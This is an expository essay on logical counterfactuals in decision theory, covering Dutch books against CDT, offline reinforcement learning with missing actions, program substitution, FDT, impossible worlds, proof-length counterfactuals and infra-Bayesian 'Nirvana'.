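The argument doesn't show which estimate is wrong, but in this case the conditional expectation of $2 seems to be. Demski therefore presents the argument as a constraint on theories of counterfactuals, not as a reason to prefer EDT. He thinks the troll bridge favours a causal agent whose estimates happen to agree with its conditional expectations over an agent that uses conditional expectations directly.

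The probability of the action sets the price of the ticket. If the agent takes the $10 with probability one in a million, the ticket is worth $0.000008, and the bookmaker can't win more than that. If the probability is zero, the agent won't pay anything for the ticket. A designer could use conditional oracles to supply the missing conditional expectation, but the ticket would still be void whenever the agent acted as expected, so the bookmaker would have no guaranteed profit.

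One reader objected that the argument also fails when the positive probability comes from epsilon-exploration. The agent sells the ticket as part of its deliberate choice, but the ticket was valuable only because exploration sometimes overrides that choice. When it does, the agent may still hold the ticket, so its loss isn't certain. Demski replied that CDT is meant to advise all agents, including those that don't always follow it, and that it still advises an exploring agent to accept the losing trades. With this reply, Demski turns the argument into a criticism of CDT's advice and gives up the claim that someone could always take money from the agent.

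*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops a related argument from problems like Newcomb's. It describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, and extends it to a Dutch book across choices made at different times.

### Learning from logged choices

In offline reinforcement learning, engineers train a system on a record of past choices, often because letting it experiment would be slow, expensive or dangerous. The system must use data from an older policy to estimate how much reward a new one would get, but the older policy may never have taken some of the actions.

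Suppose an old policy took the $5 with probability 0.99 and the $10 with probability 0.01. An engineer has a log of 1,000 choices and wants to know what a policy of always taking the $10 would earn. A standard method weights each logged reward by how much more often the new policy would take that action:

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ [new probability of the action / old probability of the action] × reward

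If the log contains 10 choices of the $10, each gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. The choices of the $5 get a weight of 0. The estimate is (10 × 100 × 10)/1,000 = $10, which is correct.

The method works only if the old policy gives a positive probability to every action that the new policy might take, in every situation where it might take it. This condition is called coverage, or positivity. If the old policy never took the $10, the weight is 1/0. EDT's formula has the same gap, although here it comes from another policy's behaviour rather than from the system's knowledge of itself.

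Even when coverage holds, some actions can be too rare for the log to give a reliable estimate. By chance, the log might contain 5 or 15 choices of the $10 instead of 10, and the estimate would then be $5 or $15. The problem grows quickly when a policy makes several choices in a row, because the weights multiply. Three rare choices with a weight of 100 each give a combined weight of a million.

Coverage also doesn't ensure that the logged rewards reflect the action itself. Suppose the old machine took the $10 only when it was damaged, and had $2 left each time after repairs. The same calculation gives (10 × 100 × 2)/1,000 = $2. Even with enough records, the engineer has repeated the cosmic-ray mistake. The engineer can avoid it only if the log includes everything that influenced both the choice and the reward, or if the old policy chose at random.

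#### What a neural network does with a missing action

A neural network returns a value for any input, so it doesn't report an error when the data contain no examples of an action. Training changes the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, to fit the logged rewards, and those changes also affect the values of actions outside the log.

A very small model shows how this works. Let the estimated values be

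Q($5) = c + w₅ and Q($10) = c + w₁₀,

where c is a weight that both actions share. All three weights start at 0, and the log contains only choices of the $5, each with a reward of 5. Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, raises c and w₅ equally until both are 2.5. It never changes w₁₀. The model ends up with Q($5) = 5, which is right, and Q($10) = 2.5, which has nothing to do with the $10 bill.

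If w₁₀ had started at 3, Q($10) would have ended at 5.5 and the system would have taken the $10. That choice would be correct only by luck, since the system would have made it even if the bill were worthless. A model given the face value of each bill could do better. After seeing bills of $1, $2 and $5, it might learn that the payoff equals the face value and extend this to the $10. The accuracy of its forecast would then depend on whether the pattern continues, which can't be determined from the log.

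Errors about untried actions are particularly harmful because the system picks the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose there are ten untried actions, and the network is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one, independently of the others. The chance that it overestimates at least one is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or more than 99.9%. The system therefore tends to choose an action whose value it has overestimated. In problems with several steps, the error spreads because the system also uses that estimate to calculate the values of the earlier actions that lead there.

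A system that can still experiment can correct such errors by trying the action and observing the reward, which is impossible for a system that has only a log of past actions and rewards.

#### Pessimism

Designers of offline systems often respond by making them pessimistic. They may lower the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data, or restrict the new policy to actions that resemble the logged ones. A simple version subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of examples n grows:

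score = average logged reward − k/√n

If k is 10 and the log contains 990 choices of the $5, the $5 scores about 4.7. The score of the $10 depends on how often the $10 appears in the log.

| Logged choices of the $10 | Penalty | Score of the $10 | Bill the system takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.8 | $10 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | $10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 2.9 | $5 |
| 0 | Unlimited | No finite score | $5 |

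The system takes the $10 if its log contains at least four examples of that choice, even though the old policy nearly always took the $5. If the log contains no examples, the system treats the $10 as the worst possible option, like an agent that assigns the worst payoff to any action it is certain not to take. Assuming the worst is sensible if the untried action is giving an untested dose of a drug. But a system trained on a log of only $5 choices will keep taking the $5, and if its own choices become the next log, that log won't contain the $10 either.

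## Can an agent be designed to avoid impossible antecedents?

Exploration makes unlikely actions more likely, but if A() is deterministic and returns 10 on a given input, it will never return 5 on that input, however often the agent explores on other inputs. A designer can either put something else in the "if" clause or keep the impossible antecedent and build a theory of what follows from it.

### Substituting another program

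Suppose the designer writes the universe as a function U(X) that returns the amount program X earns at the table. Let F5 be a program that always returns 5 and F10 one that always returns 10. The agent computes that U(F5) = 5 and U(F10) = 10, and copies the program that earned more. The antecedent "F5 returns 5" is true, so the conditional about the $5 is not vacuous. Benson-Tilsen notes that this method gives the correct value of every policy as long as the payoff depends only on the program's output.

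Substitution also blocks the spurious proof from Löb's theorem, because the agent can't make "U(F10) = 0" true by taking the $5.

A later design replaces one choice at a time. To evaluate a choice in a given situation, the agent considers a modified agent that makes that choice there and otherwise runs the original code, with its self-description updated to describe the modified agent. Suppose the agent first names a bill and then picks one up, and keeps it only if the two match. To evaluate naming the $10, it considers a modified agent that always names the $10. Because the modified agent's self-description includes this choice, it picks up the $10 as well, so naming the $10 is worth $10.

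The twin prisoner's dilemma is harder. As before, each twin gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. The agent tests a program that always cooperates and one that always defects, and the result depends on how many players the designer replaces.

| What the designer replaces | Always cooperate | Always defect | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
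| The agent only, when the copy cooperates | 2 | 3 | Defect |
| The agent only, when the copy defects | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| The agent and its copy | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |

If the designer overlooks the copy, the agent defects. The copy runs the same program, so it defects too, and each gets 1.

A text search would find an exact copy of the agent but miss one with renamed variables or one in another programming language. No general procedure can determine whether two programs always give the same output. Two quite different programs may also depend on the same mathematical fact, so learning one's output gives information about the other's. Benson-Tilsen was interested in agents that recognize their own copies, and declined to use substitution for these reasons.

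Substitution can also go wrong when the other player reads source code. Suppose the opponent cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on the opponent's. The opponent defects against a program that always cooperates, so an agent that substitutes such a program for itself values cooperating at 0 and defecting at 1. The agent defects, although a program that cooperated conditionally could have earned 2.

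Many opponents are neither copies of the agent nor unrelated to it. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that takes the same action as the agent 90% of the time. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so they recommend cooperating. A designer who can only replace a program or leave it alone cannot represent this partial correlation.

Meulemans and colleagues let the agent learn such similarities instead of listing copies in advance. Their agents give higher initial probability to worlds with shorter descriptions. A world that contains the same program twice has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, because the description includes the program only once. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, with these initial probabilities, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. An agent that recognizes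 its twin will treat its own cooperation as evidence that the twin cooperates.

They also prove that such agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium" if their hypotheses include the true world. Each agent's policy is then best by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. This is a promising way to find copies, but the agents still choose by conditional probability, so their beliefs about actions that nobody takes may be poor.

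A system that only makes forecasts can sometimes avoid impossible antecedents by answering a different question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that users could ask what would happen if somebody deleted its answer before it influenced anything. That antecedent is normally false but possible. If a query contradicts the system's training data, however, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. The paper suggests using a second copy of the system to check whether showing people the answer might do harm. This could limit the damage, but the probability would still be undefined. The deleted-answer question also doesn't help an agent choosing between two bills, because the agent has to know what its choice leads to.

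### Conditioning on a policy

UDT puts a policy in the "if" clause, in the form "my algorithm always follows this policy". Soares and Fallenstein's evidential blackmail problem shows why this can be better than conditioning on an action. A company may be about to suffer a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million, and the agent thinks this has a probability of 0.4%. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and who can predict the agent perfectly, will send a message demanding $100 million in exactly two cases:

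- There is no scandal, and the agent would pay.
- There is a scandal, and the agent would refuse.

The agent gets the message and knows all this. If it conditions on paying, it infers that there is no scandal and expects to lose $100 million. If it conditions on refusing, it infers that there is a scandal and expects to lose $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

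An agent that conditions on its policy before it gets the message reaches a different answer and refuses to pay. If its policy is to pay, it loses $100 million with probability 99.6% and $150 million with probability 0.4%, an average of $100.2 million. If its policy is to refuse, it loses $150 million with probability 0.4%, an average of $0.6 million.

A full policy specifies a response to every possible observation, so its probability may be tiny or zero. In 2017, Garrabrant considered a smaller antecedent, "if I observe o, I do a". He wanted an agent to suppose this without first updating on o, and asked what it would mean to condition on that sentence.

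One answer is to read "if the agent observes o, it does a" as a material conditional. Conditioning on it rules out the cases where the agent observes o and doesn't do a, but this also changes the probability of o. Suppose an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. A warning light comes on with probability 1/2, and when it does, the agent has to pay $20 for repairs whichever bill it takes. The agent expects to take the $10 if the light stays off. If the light comes on, it expects to take the $10 with probability 0.9 and the $5 with probability 0.1.

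- "If the light comes on, I take the $5" rules out 0.45 of the probability. The light now has a probability of 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, and the expected payoff is about $7.73.
- "If the light comes on, I take the $10" rules out only 0.05. The light has a probability of 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47, and the expected payoff is about $0.53.

The agent therefore plans to take the $5 if the light comes on. It expects to break the first rule whenever the light is on, so supposing that it keeps the rule raises the probability that the light is off. If it assigned probability zero to taking the $5 when the light was on, supposing the first rule would make it certain that the light was off. The material conditional avoids dividing by zero here, but only by ruling out the situation the agent was planning for.

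Garrabrant preferred a method that leaves the probability of o alone:

Q(x) = P(x and not-o) + P(o) × P(x|o and a)

He arrived at it by looking for the distribution closest to the agent's original one in which the agent always does a after observing o. Some ways of measuring closeness give the same result as the material conditional. With the formula above, the warning light keeps its probability of 1/2. The plan to take the $5 is worth −$2.50 and the plan to take the $10 is worth $0, so the agent correctly plans to take the $10.

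The last term still divides by P(o and a), so the value is undefined if the agent is certain that it won't do a after observing o. The first term is the same for every action, so the formula ranks actions exactly as EDT does after the agent has observed o, and it recommends paying in the blackmail problem. The table gives expected losses in millions of dollars for an agent that initially thinks it is equally likely to be the kind that pays or the kind that refuses.

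| What the agent conditions on | Loss if it pays | Loss if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message and the action | 100 | 150 | Pay |
| The material conditional | 50.2 | 1.2 | Refuse |
| Garrabrant's formula | 50.3 | 75.3 | Pay |
| The whole policy | 100.2 | 0.6 | Refuse |

The material conditional gives the right choice here but the wrong figures, and the warning light example shows that an agent can't rely on it.

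Garrabrant recognized that his agent would believe it could never change the probability of its own observations. His example was the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent sees whether one box contains $1 million before it chooses. The predictor puts the million in only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other box after seeing the million. An agent that treats the probability of seeing the million as fixed will plan to take both boxes, and so will find only the $1,000.

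He suggested conditioning on every instance of the agent following the same rule, including the predictor's model of the agent. He found this unsatisfying because the agent would have to know in advance where all its copies were, a requirement that also limits substitution.

### Changing what an algorithm returns

Functional decision theory (FDT), developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, keeps the impossible antecedent. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, explains it with a decision function f that returns b when given problem x. To evaluate another action c, the agent asks what would happen if f(x) = c, which is logically impossible because f(x) = b. Topper treats this as a conceptual tool and hopes the agent can still derive what the impossible statement implies. He argues that any optimal decision function must deal with such questions,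 because it has to evaluate actions it will not choose. This claim seems too strong, since an agent that substitutes F5 and F10 can compare the two bills without asking what A() would do if it returned something else.

The usual formalization is a graph like those used for causal interventions, with an added node for the algorithm's output. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, arrows run from this node to the agent's and the copy's actions, and from both actions to the payoff. The agent sets the node to "cooperate" and calculates a payoff of 2, then sets it to "defect" and calculates a payoff of 1. It does not check whether arithmetic allows the value it sets, just as an ordinary intervention sets an action without regard to its causes.

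Soares and Fallenstein compare this with a CDT agent that can rewrite its own code. If the agent knows that somebody will copy it tomorrow, it rewrites itself today so that it will cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If the copy already exists, the agent treats the copy's choices as fixed and sees no reason to change. An agent that uses a graph with a node for the algorithm makes the same choice in both cases.

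In another of their examples, a blackmailer predicts the agent from a copy of its original source code, and the agent can rewrite itself before any blackmail takes place. A CDT agent won't commit to refusing, because the copy predates any rewrite and the agent thinks its decision can't affect what the copy does. If it is certain that the blackmail will happen anyway, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid making the commitment, since that plus the $100 million demand is still less than the $150 million it would lose by refusing.

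It is hard to determine where the arrows in a logical graph should go. Engineers can test an arrow in a physical graph by flipping a switch and watching the light, but nobody can make A() return 5 on an input for which it returns 10. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it wasn't clear how to represent logical relations in a graph, or how a change to one node should affect the others. Suppose a designer adds a separate node, with no link to A(), for a program that is identical to A() except for one extra safety check. When the agent considers different outputs of A(), it treats the other program's output as fixed, even though the two programs almost always agree.

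### Worlds where arithmetic fails

The standard semantics makes every counterpossible (a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent) true. Daniel Nolan, Francesco Berto and others avoid this by adding impossible worlds, including worlds where a program that actually returns 10 returns 5 instead. Then "If A() returned 5, U() would return 5" can be true while "If A() returned 5, U() would return 1,000,000" is false. Nolan suggested that every possible world might be closer to ours than any impossible one, so that ordinary counterfactuals would keep their truth values.

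The theory still needs a way to order the impossible worlds. In the two-bills example, the nearest world where A() returns 5 is presumably one where U() still pays according to its code. In the twins example, suppose that A() in fact defects. In one impossible world, A() cooperates on both machines. In another, it cooperates on the agent's machine and defects on the copy's. The second world changes only one action, but it gives one program two outputs on the same input. The agent cooperates if the first world is nearer and defects if the second is, but the idea of an impossible world doesn't determine which is nearer.

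Timothy Williamson, who defends the standard verdict, points out that mathematicians accept pairs of counterpossibles with contradictory consequents. If there were a largest prime p, then p! + 1 would be prime, because no number from 2 to p divides it. It would also not be prime, because it is larger than p. A mathematician accepts both and concludes that there is no largest prime. Williamson also objects that if we use impossible worlds to evaluate counterfactuals, replacing one name for a thing with another can change a counterfactual's truth value.

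His second objection matters for the twins because "the agent's program" and "the copy's program" name the same program. The agent should cooperate only if supposing that one cooperates means supposing that the other does. An impossible-worlds theory would need an extra rule to guarantee that the first supposition brings the second with it.

### Counterfactuals from short proofs

Garrabrant's conjecture about proof length offered a way to choose between the consequences of an impossible antecedent, by treating the conditional with the much shorter proof as the genuine counterfactual. The idea fits the simplest version of the two-bill problem. Proving "if A() = 5, then U() = 5" in PA takes only one line of U(). Proving "if A() = 5, then U() is not 5" requires first refuting A() = 5, which may require tracing a long program.

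Garrabrant deliberately left "genuine", "much shorter" and the proof system undefined and relied on examples where people have clear intuitions. In Newcomb's problem, "the box is empty" should follow from "I take both boxes", even for an agent that takes only one.

In Eisenstat's counterexample, action 2 pays 5, and action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10". *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives the full argument by which PA proves that action 1 pays 0:

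1. Suppose that A() = 1 and the payoff is not 0. PA must then be consistent, because U() would otherwise have paid 0.
2. Since A() = 1, the agent found a proof of "if A() = 1, then U() = 10". PA can check that proof and the agent's code, so it also proves A() = 1, and therefore U() = 10.
3. A consistent PA can't also prove "if A() = 1, then U() = 0". So adding the assumptions from step 1 to PA does not produce a contradiction.
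4. PA with those assumptions has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it must be inconsistent.
5. PA therefore refutes the assumptions, which means it proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 0".

Peano arithmetic can't prove the opposite conditional because it can't prove its own consistency, so the conjecture wrongly implies that action 1 would have yielded 0.

The post places the mistake in step 2, an inference from the action back to the proof search that caused it. The inference is logically valid, but a counterfactual about an action shouldn't revise the action's causes. An intervention on a causal graph prevents this by cutting the links between the action and its causes, but proofs have no equivalent operation. For an agent that searches only proofs of up to n characters, the length of the misleading proof grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, while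 any proof of the opposite conditional is longer than n.

Eisenstat and others discussed whether counterfactuals depend on what a person knows. Someone who knows that PA is consistent would say that action 1 yields 10, while someone who reasons only in PA would give a different answer. This difference would make sense if PA left the payoff open, but PA proves that the payoff is 0.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea by adding the facts that people want to hold fixed. Starting from a set of premises, which may be inconsistent, it gives Q the value

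length of the shortest proof of not-Q / (length of the shortest proof of Q + length of the shortest proof of not-Q).

If Q can be proved in 100 characters and not-Q needs 900, Q gets a value of 0.9. For Eisenstat's programs, the premises are that PA is consistent and that A() = 1. Reading U() gives a short proof that the payoff is 10, while a proof that it is 0 has to include the incompleteness theorem, so the payoff of 10 gets a value near 1.

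The method gives moderate values when the premises quickly lead to a contradiction. This seems reasonable in some cases. A mathematician can say a fair amount about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is very long, but much less about what would follow if a simple sum had a different answer. However, mathematicians reasoned sensibly in naive set theory before Russell found a short contradiction in it, and the method doesn't explain how.

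Eisenstat also found a counterexample to the revised conjecture. He said it wasn't deep, because it is easy to write statements that are hard to evaluate. *Counterfactual Induction* nevertheless uses proof length to define what happens in impossible worlds. It modifies the logical inductor and replaces ordinary probabilities with more general "valuations". A definition of this kind always gives an answer, but it may not be the one people want. For example, if 52 × 63 were 3,126, then 51 × 63 would presumably be 3,063. It doesn't seem to follow that some map would need five colours, even though the false product leads quickly to a contradiction, which makes that easy to prove too.

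### An infinite reward for a wrong prediction

Vanessa Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel as a framework for agents whose environment may not match any hypothesis they can consider, or may simulate what they will do (AXRP, 2021, podcast). An infra-Bayesian agent can keep a set of hypotheses without giving each one a probability, and value each policy by its worst result across the set.

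In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the natural hypothesis is "the prediction matches what I do", which refers to the agent's own choice. The framework replaces it with two hypotheses that don't, one in which the predictor expected the agent to take one box and one in which it expected the agent to take both. The agent can contradict either hypothesis, so the designer adds a rule that a wrong prediction gives an infinite reward, which Kosoy and Appel call "Nirvana".

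| Policy | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Without the infinite rewards, it would take both boxes, because the worst result would be $1,000 for taking both and $0 for taking one.

The hypothesis "the predictor expected one box, and I take both" is consistent, so the agent can describe it. The infinite reward then ensures that the worst case is never one where the predictor is wrong. If the predictor is perfect, the agent never receives the infinite reward or finds out that the promise was empty. The same method makes the agent cooperate with its twin, because the worst result is 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

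The method depends on worst-case reasoning, because an agent that averaged over the two hypotheses would value both policies at infinity. A designer could instead give a wrong prediction a reward of minus infinity and tell the agent to assume the best case. But combining minus infinity with the worst case would make all policies equally bad.

For the two bills, the hypotheses are that the agent will take the $5 and that it will take the $10. The worst result is $5 for the smaller bill and $10 for the larger one, so the agent takes the $10. If it had only the first hypothesis, it would assign infinite reward to taking the $10 and take it. This would refute the hypothesis, so the infinite reward would work like the chicken rule.

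The method can fail when the predictor's forecast is about a situation that never arises. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor who expects the agent to take both boxes leaves out the million. The agent never sees the million, so it has no chance to prove the forecast wrong. Its worst result is $1,000 whatever it planned to do on seeing the million, so the two policies tie. If the predictor put the million in anyway, even very rarely, the agent could contradict the forecast, and planning to take one box would be the better policy.

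Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. They tested it on a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the other. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy α expects one box with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The expected reward is therefore

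11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The infra-Bayesian agent should take one box when α is above 0.55 and both when it is below, and it did so in the simulations. Aryal and colleagues say that it succeeds for the correct reason, unlike an EDT agent that makes the same choice. But they gave the infra-Bayesian agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on p, and they note that it had nothing to learn. Any agent that maximized this formula would choose the same way, so the experiment does not test whether infra-Bayesian agents can work out for themselves what their choices control. The experiment also did not include infinite rewards.

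Their other experiments measure how much an agent loses by assuming the worst. In one, the better of two options sometimes carries a hidden risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of the worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1% to be risky fell short of the best policy by a median of about 610, and the infra-Bayesian agent by about 10. When only 1% of the worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent fell short by about 40, and a Bayesian agent with correct expectations by 0.4.

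### Are there correct logical counterfactuals?

Researchers disagree about the goal. On one view, there is a fact about what would happen if A() returned 5, and the task is to find a definition that captures it. Soares and Fallenstein's claim that a counterfactual has to respect the logical links between copies fits this view. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) similarly separates the facts from the agent's beliefs about them for ordinary causal questions. Sjölander's structural equations determine what an agent would really get from each act, and the agent has a subjective model of those equations that may be wrong. Under his "personal decision theory", the agent should maximize its own counterfactual utility according to that model. He judges a theory by how well a population would do if everybody had to follow it.

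This separation is harder to make for logical counterfactuals. An experiment can often reveal that a causal model is wrong about what an untaken act would have led to, but no experiment shows what A() would have earned by returning something it can't return.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes a second view, which Eisenstat favoured for some time, that counterfactuals are subjective in the way that probabilities are. The axioms of probability rule out incoherent combinations of beliefs, such as giving rain and no rain probabilities that don't add up to 1, but they don't determine how likely rain is. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise specify which combinations of counterfactual beliefs are coherent and leave the choice among them to the agent.

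Under one widely accepted axiom, if an agent believes that doing a would lead to o, and it does a, then o must happen. Sjölander's equations satisfy the same condition, called "consistency". The axiom lets an agent test a counterfactual by making its antecedent true, which the agent might do on purpose when the information is valuable enough to justify the action. The axiom doesn't constrain beliefs about actions that the agent never takes, so an agent that never takes the $10 could go on believing that it pays nothing.

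Adding more axioms can bring back the original problem. If a counterfactual had to respect everything that logic implies, an agent that had proved A() ≠ 5 could not suppose A() = 5 without contradiction. Demski's Dutch book, by contrast, penalizes agents whose counterfactual estimates differ from their conditional expectations.

Demski also describes a third view, on which supposing an action is the same as learning that it has happened. EDT and proof-based agents both work this way, and he rejects it because such agents refuse to cross the troll's bridge. He proposes that counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal in situations that really occur, but not by definition. At the bridge, both expectations for crossing could be 10. Under the assumption that crossing is provably bad, the conditional expectation would drop, but the counterfactual one could stay at 10. The agent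 would then cross even under that assumption, and the argument based on Löb's theorem would fail.

He suggests that an agent might learn to make the two expectations agree as it gathers experience. But he had not worked out which axioms would achieve this, and he lists the question among the open problems.
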